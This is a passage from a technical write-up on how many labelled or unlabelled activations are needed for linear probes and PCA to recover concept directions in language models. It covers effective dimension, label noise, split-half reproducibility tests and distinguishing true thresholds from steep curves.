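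A decisive experiment would vary the number of labels and the flip rate together on the same activations. If random flips only weaken the signal, the curves for different flip rates should coincide when plotted against nb². For example, 6,250 labels with 30% flips should do as well as 1,000 correct ones. Systematic errors at the same overall rate should break this pattern, because their curve would level off below the accuracy that correct labels allow.

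The experiment would also need to test two kinds of concept. If a concept has an average linear signal, accuracy should start rising with the first labels. If a concept is symmetric, such as whether an answer agrees with the user's opinion, a label-weighted covariance should not reveal the concept's direction until nb²/d reaches a fixed value.

Finally, the experiment would have to vary the dimension d, since only a true threshold gets sharper as d grows. The relative width of the transition should halve as d increases from 512 to 4,096. Models with different d also represent concepts with different strengths, so the experimenter would have to measure the concept's strength in each model and compare models at equal strength.

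## How can one test whether a real model is above the threshold?

An analyst can estimate the three quantities the formulas need: the noise in the activations, the separation ‖μ‖ between the clusters, and the label signal b. The spread of activations among statements with the same label approximates the noise. If two people label each statement and make independent random errors at the same rate, they agree with probability (1 + b²)/2, so 58% agreement means b = 0.4. If the analyst averages the product of label and activation separately on two halves of the data, the inner product of the two averages estimates b²‖μ‖². The formulas assume round Gaussian clouds, and it is harder to know whether they apply to activations that are neither round nor Gaussian.

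### Effective dimension

A direction in which activations barely vary adds almost no noise to an estimate, so it shouldn't count as much as the others. The effective dimension, or participation ratio, allows for this:

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

Here Σ is the noise covariance, tr Σ is the sum of the variances along its principal directions, and tr(Σ²) is the sum of their squares. Oskin describes the ratio (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum (*Off-Axis, On Purpose*, 2026). It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance.

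If we also define a typical noise variance σ² = tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), then tr Σ = σ²d_eff. The squared overlap from averaging label times activation becomes

c² = b²‖μ‖² / (b²‖μ‖² + σ²d_eff/n).

PCA's threshold becomes roughly λ/σ² > √(d_eff/n), the BBP condition with d_eff in place of d. *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (Seo, 2026) proves a threshold for uneven noise that approaches this one when there are many more dimensions than samples.

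Suppose 100 of the 4,096 directions have noise variance 1 and the other 3,996 have variance 0.01. Then d_eff is 195 and σ² is 0.72. The concept may lie along a strong direction with ‖μ‖ = 1, or along a weak one with ‖μ‖ = 0.1. A perfect probe is 84% accurate in both cases, but the data requirements are very different:

| | Equal noise, d = 4,096 | Concept in a strong direction | Concept in a weak direction |
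|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for c² = 0.5 | 4,096 | 140 | 14,000 |
| The same with 30% flips | 25,600 | 875 | 87,500 |
| Unlabelled activations for PCA | 4,096 | 100 | 4,100 |

The raw width overestimates the number of labels needed by a factor of 29 in one case and underestimates it by a factor of 3.4 in the other. Effective dimension isn't enough on its own, because the number also depends on where the concept lies. PCA's threshold is also misleading in the weak case, because the concept's component would rank 101st, behind all the strong noise directions.

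Rescaling every direction to variance 1 brings both cases back to 4,096 correct labels. This helps a lot if the concept is in a weak direction, but wastes labels if it is in a strong one.

A small sample makes the estimate of d_eff too low. With n activations, the naive estimate is approximately 1/(1/d_eff + 1/n), so 1,000 activations with equal noise in 4,096 dimensions would give about 800 instead of 4,096. Subtracting 1/n from the reciprocal of the estimate corrects this. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) recommends computing the covariance in double precision when a model has extremely large activations, and used at least ten samples per dimension to test the smallest variances.

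### What activation spectra look like

Published estimates of effective dimension range from almost 1 to nearly the full width. Oskin trained models the size of GPT-2 small (width 768) and found a participation ratio of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last layer. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a participation ratio of 1.4 at the last layer of the original GPT-2 small, and 113, 23 and 31 in three other models. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effective rank of Llama-3.1-8B's main activations was about 90% of the width.

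Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Wang and colleagues measure the entropy of the singular values, which are standard deviations and so differ less from one another than variances do. They also leave out activations of extreme size. If the variance of the j-th principal direction falls as j^(−a) in 4,096 dimensions, the two measures give:

| Exponent a | Participation ratio | Effective rank from singular values |
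|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 3,920 |
| 0.7 | 470 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 48 | 3,140 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 2,590 |

An effective rank of 90% can therefore occur with a participation ratio of a few hundred. The formulas here depend on tr Σ and tr(Σ²), so the participation ratio is the right measure to use.

A few outlier coordinates can also dominate the result. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest single coordinate accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, and up to 17% in some models. A 9% share alone keeps the participation ratio below 123, however the remaining variance is distributed. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), models with very large activations needed only one or two components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in their middle layers, while Llama-3-8B needed hundreds. Calculating d_eff both with and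 without clipping the outliers is therefore sensible.

The spectra of real models mostly seem to follow a power law, whereas the theory assumes a flat background with a few spikes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found approximate power laws in OLMo and Pythia models. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) fitted power laws to models with up to 3.57 billion parameters, but only over selected ranges, such as the 100th to the 200th eigenvalue. It also found that models trained to the same loss with different batch sizes had different spectra, so the exponent can't be taken from a similar model. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found a much weaker power law in raw activations than in sparse autoencoder features.

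A model can show a power law without having learned any particular concept. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) attributes it to Zipf's law, the power law that word frequencies follow. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that even when a layer's weights are random, its output has almost the same exponent as its input.

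High variance is also a poor indicator of usefulness. OLMo-2-7B answered 97.0% of a set of science questions correctly. It still scored 96.6% after Li and colleagues removed its ten highest-variance directions, but 15.5% when they kept only those ten. Many useful concepts may therefore be in the table's last column, where a low effective dimension doesn't make them easy to find.

### Universality and where it breaks

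The formulas can work even if real activations aren't Gaussian. El Firdoussi and Seddik note that their classifier's limiting accuracy depends only on the means and covariances of the two classes, a property called universality. It holds because a probe's output is the sum of thousands of small contributions, which is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. They assume that each activation is a mean plus a linear mixture of independent variables with bounded fourth moments. Real activations can violate this assumption in several ways.

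**Heavy tails.** If one statement in a thousand has noise 100 times as large as the others, the average noise variance rises by a factor of 11, and averaging needs 11 times as many labels. PCA is even more sensitive. With 4,096 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the noise bulk ends at 4, but one activation three times as long as the rest produces an eigenvalue above 9, with an eigenvector that represents only that statement. Deleting or clipping the statements that contribute most to an eigenvector shows whether this has happened.

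**Dependent samples.** Paraphrases of one sentence provide less information than separate sentences. If 4,096 correctly labelled statements come in groups of ten paraphrases, and the noise within a group has correlation 0.5, they provide only as much information as 4,096/5.5 ≈ 745 independent statements. At ‖μ‖ = 1, the squared overlap falls from 0.50 to 0.15. Datasets built from a few templates probably have this problem.

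Seo's theorem requires the spikes to have clearly different strengths. If a concept occupies two directions of equal variance, PCA can find the plane they span, but the axes it returns within that plane are arbitrary. Two large samples could then give quite different top eigenvectors even though PCA had recovered the concept from both. Comparing the planes instead of the individual vectors avoids this problem.

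Fine-tuning changes the feature covariance as well as the classifier. When Li and colleagues followed a Llama-3.1-8B model through post-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training increased its effective rank, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced it. An analyst therefore has to measure the spectrum again after each stage. The analyst should also use statements the model wasn't trained on, because a model that has memorized a wrong label may encode that label in its activations for the statement, where a probe would detect it.

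### The split-half test

We can often skip the formulas and measure how reproducible a direction is. We split the statements into two halves, fit a direction on each, and take the cosine between the two directions. Each direction has a part of length c along the concept, plus noise unrelated to the noise in the other half. The cosine is therefore about c², the square of each direction's overlap with the concept.

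In the running example with ‖μ‖ = 1, 30% flips and 4,096 labels in each half, averaging each half separately should give two directions with a cosine of about 0.14. Unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so 0.14 is clear evidence of a signal, even though each probe is only 64% accurate. Each half's direction has an overlap of about √0.14 ≈ 0.37 with the true direction. If the cosine between the halves is s, using all the data should give a squared overlap of 2s/(1 + s), which is about 0.24 here.

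A low cosine is less informative, because the signal can exist and still be too weak to detect. Marks and Tegmark's smallest dataset has 354 statements. With that many statements and 30% of the labels flipped, the expected cosine is 0.007, well within the noise. Detecting the signal reliably would take about 1,200 labels in each half.

The comparison value of 0.016 also assumes equal noise in all directions. Unrelated noise vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/√d_eff. If d_eff is 50, that is 0.14, and noise alone could produce the result above. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this effect in Llama 3.1 8B in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They calculated that if two layers' outputs were independent, their cosine would vary about twice as much with the real distributions as with distributions that have equal variance in all directions.

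It is safer to get the comparison value by shuffling the labels within each half, refitting, and repeating this a few hundred times. Three precautions matter:

- The halves must not share statements. Two random subsamples that each contain 80% of the data have a cosine of about 0.8 even if every label is a coin toss.
- Paraphrases and statements from the same template should stay in the same half, and the analyst should shuffle their labels as a group if they share one.
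- The analyst should subtract the average activation first. Otherwise, if one label is more common, both estimates will point partly along that average.

The test can rule out a direction that is only noise. It can't show that the direction is the intended one, because systematic errors repeat in both halves. The careless and the biased labeller from earlier, who are both right 80% of the time, show how misleading this can be:

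| Labels per half | Careless: split-half cosine | Careless: overlap with v | Biased: split-half cosine | Biased: overlap with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 40,960 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 409,600 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The biased labeller scores higher at every size, including those where its direction is worse. The cosine estimates the squared overlap with whichever direction the labels follow on average.

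Comparing two labellers can reveal the difference. Dividing the cosine between their fitted directions by the square root of the product of their split-half cosines gives an estimate of the cosine between the directions they would converge to with more labels. With 40,960 labels each, these two labellers' fitted directions have a cosine of 0.63, which the correction raises to 0.81, the true value. At least one of them must be converging to a direction other than v. If both had the same misconception, the corrected cosine would be 1 and the test would miss it.

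### An eigenvalue that survives on new data

For unlabelled activations, the usual test is to look for eigenvalues above the edge of the noise bulk. Calculating that edge requires the noise variance. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) sets the variance from a chosen quantile of the observed eigenvalues and treats everything above the resulting edge as signal. This worked well for compressing BERT, an older language model, but the number of outliers depends on the quantile, and with a power-law spectrum no choice is clearly right. In the example with 100 strong noise directions, about 100 eigenvalues would lie above an edge fitted to the small eigenvalues, even with no concept present.

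Measuring the variance along the top eigenvector on new data works better. In the running example with 8,192 activations, noise alone gives a top eigenvalue of 2.91 and a concept with ‖μ‖ = 1 gives 3.00, so the two are hard to tell apart. But if we take the top eigenvector from one sample and measure the variance along it in another, noise gives 1.00 and the concept gives 1 + λc² = 1.33, with a sampling error of about 0.02. When the noise is uneven, the comparison value is no longer 1 and has to be estimated from statements in which the concept doesn't vary, such as a set of true statements.

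If a concept has no average linear signal, the same check works on the label-weighted covariance, with shuffled labels for comparison. An outlier that appears only with the real labels can't come from a high-variance feature unrelated to them. If no outlier appears, this matrix doesn't reveal the concept at this sample size, though another method still might.

### Adding labels and adding noise

The way the split-half cosine s grows with the number of statements shows whether a method has a threshold. For averaging, s/(1 − s) = nb²‖μ‖²/d, a straight line through the origin. For PCA, it is (αλ² − 1)/(λ + 1), where α = n/d, which is also a straight line but reaches zero at the threshold. At ‖μ‖ = 1, with 30% flips for averaging and no labels for PCA, the values are:

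| Statements per half | Averaging: s | Averaging: s/(1 − s) | PCA: s | PCA: s/(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 12,288 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 16,384 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.5 |

An analyst can estimate the threshold by measuring PCA's line well above it, where finite-size effects are small, and extending the line back to zero. This avoids looking for the transition where those effects blur it most. The estimate is approximate because uneven noise will bend the line somewhat.

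A second check is to flip more labels at random. Flipping another 15% multiplies b by 0.7 and b² by 0.49, so it should do about as much harm as discarding half the labels. If it does much more harm, the fitting method may be the problem, as with an unpenalized probe near n = d. But this check can't identify anything about the errors already in the labels, because a direction learned from a biased labeller would lose reproducibility at the same rate.

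### A small trusted set

Only independent information about the truth can rule out a rival concept. A few correct labels can be enough to answer a simple question. For example, about 35 can show that a direction with 76% accuracy does better than guessing. Showing that it also beats noisy labels with 70% accuracy takes about 1,000 correct labels, because the difference is smaller and both are often wrong.

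Trusted statements are most useful when the intended concept and a suspected rival imply different labels for them, as with common misconceptions. The analyst should use part of the trusted set to choose the layer and method, and reserve the rest for the final test.

Trusted labels are most informative alongside the split-half test. If the cosine approaches 1 while accuracy on the trusted set stays low, more labels of the same kind won't help. Either the labels match a rival concept, or the model doesn't separate the intended concept well enough at that layer. Training a probe on correct labels can distinguish these explanations, but it may require many more correct labels than the trusted set contains.

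### Threshold, steep curve or thresholded metric

A smooth improvement can look abrupt if the score counts only complete success. Suppose a task counts as solved only when the model gets all 20 of its independent judgments right. As the model's accuracy on each judgment rises from 75% to 85% to 95%, the share of solved tasks rises from 0.3% to 4% to 36%. Plotting the overlap, the split-half cosine or the accuracy on single judgments avoids this effect.

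A summary can also make a smooth curve sound like a threshold. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes a sharp transition at a power-law exponent of about 1.2. Below it, at least half of the directions are needed to explain 80% of the variance, and above it, fewer than 10% are enough. For an exact power law in 3,072 dimensions, however, the share of directions needed falls quickly but without a transition, from 64% at an exponent of 0.5 to 18% at 1 and 4% at 1.2.

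One can also miss a true threshold, because it can look gradual. By the finite-size formula, PCA's transition spans about 10% of the critical spike strength at n = d = 4,096. Replacing 4,096 with 50, as a rough guide for activations with an effective dimension of 50, gives 43%. Failing to see a jump is therefore weak evidence against one, and Wu and Sahai's simulations didn't show theirs either.

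Comparing models of different widths may not show whether a model is above the threshold, because a wider model doesn't necessarily have a higher effective dimension. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the participation ratio of the subspaces most closely tied to a model's predictions did not rise with width.

Alternatively, one can add artificial dimensions to a single model's activations. The concept stays equally strong, while each block of k independent noise coordinates with variance τ adds kτ² to tr(Σ²). In the running example, adding 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 should double PCA's threshold, from 4,096 activations to 8,192. If the threshold is real, adding still more coordinates should make the overlap rise more steeply when plotted against the number of activations divided by the predicted threshold. If the curve keeps the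 same shape, the original rise was steep but not evidence of a threshold.
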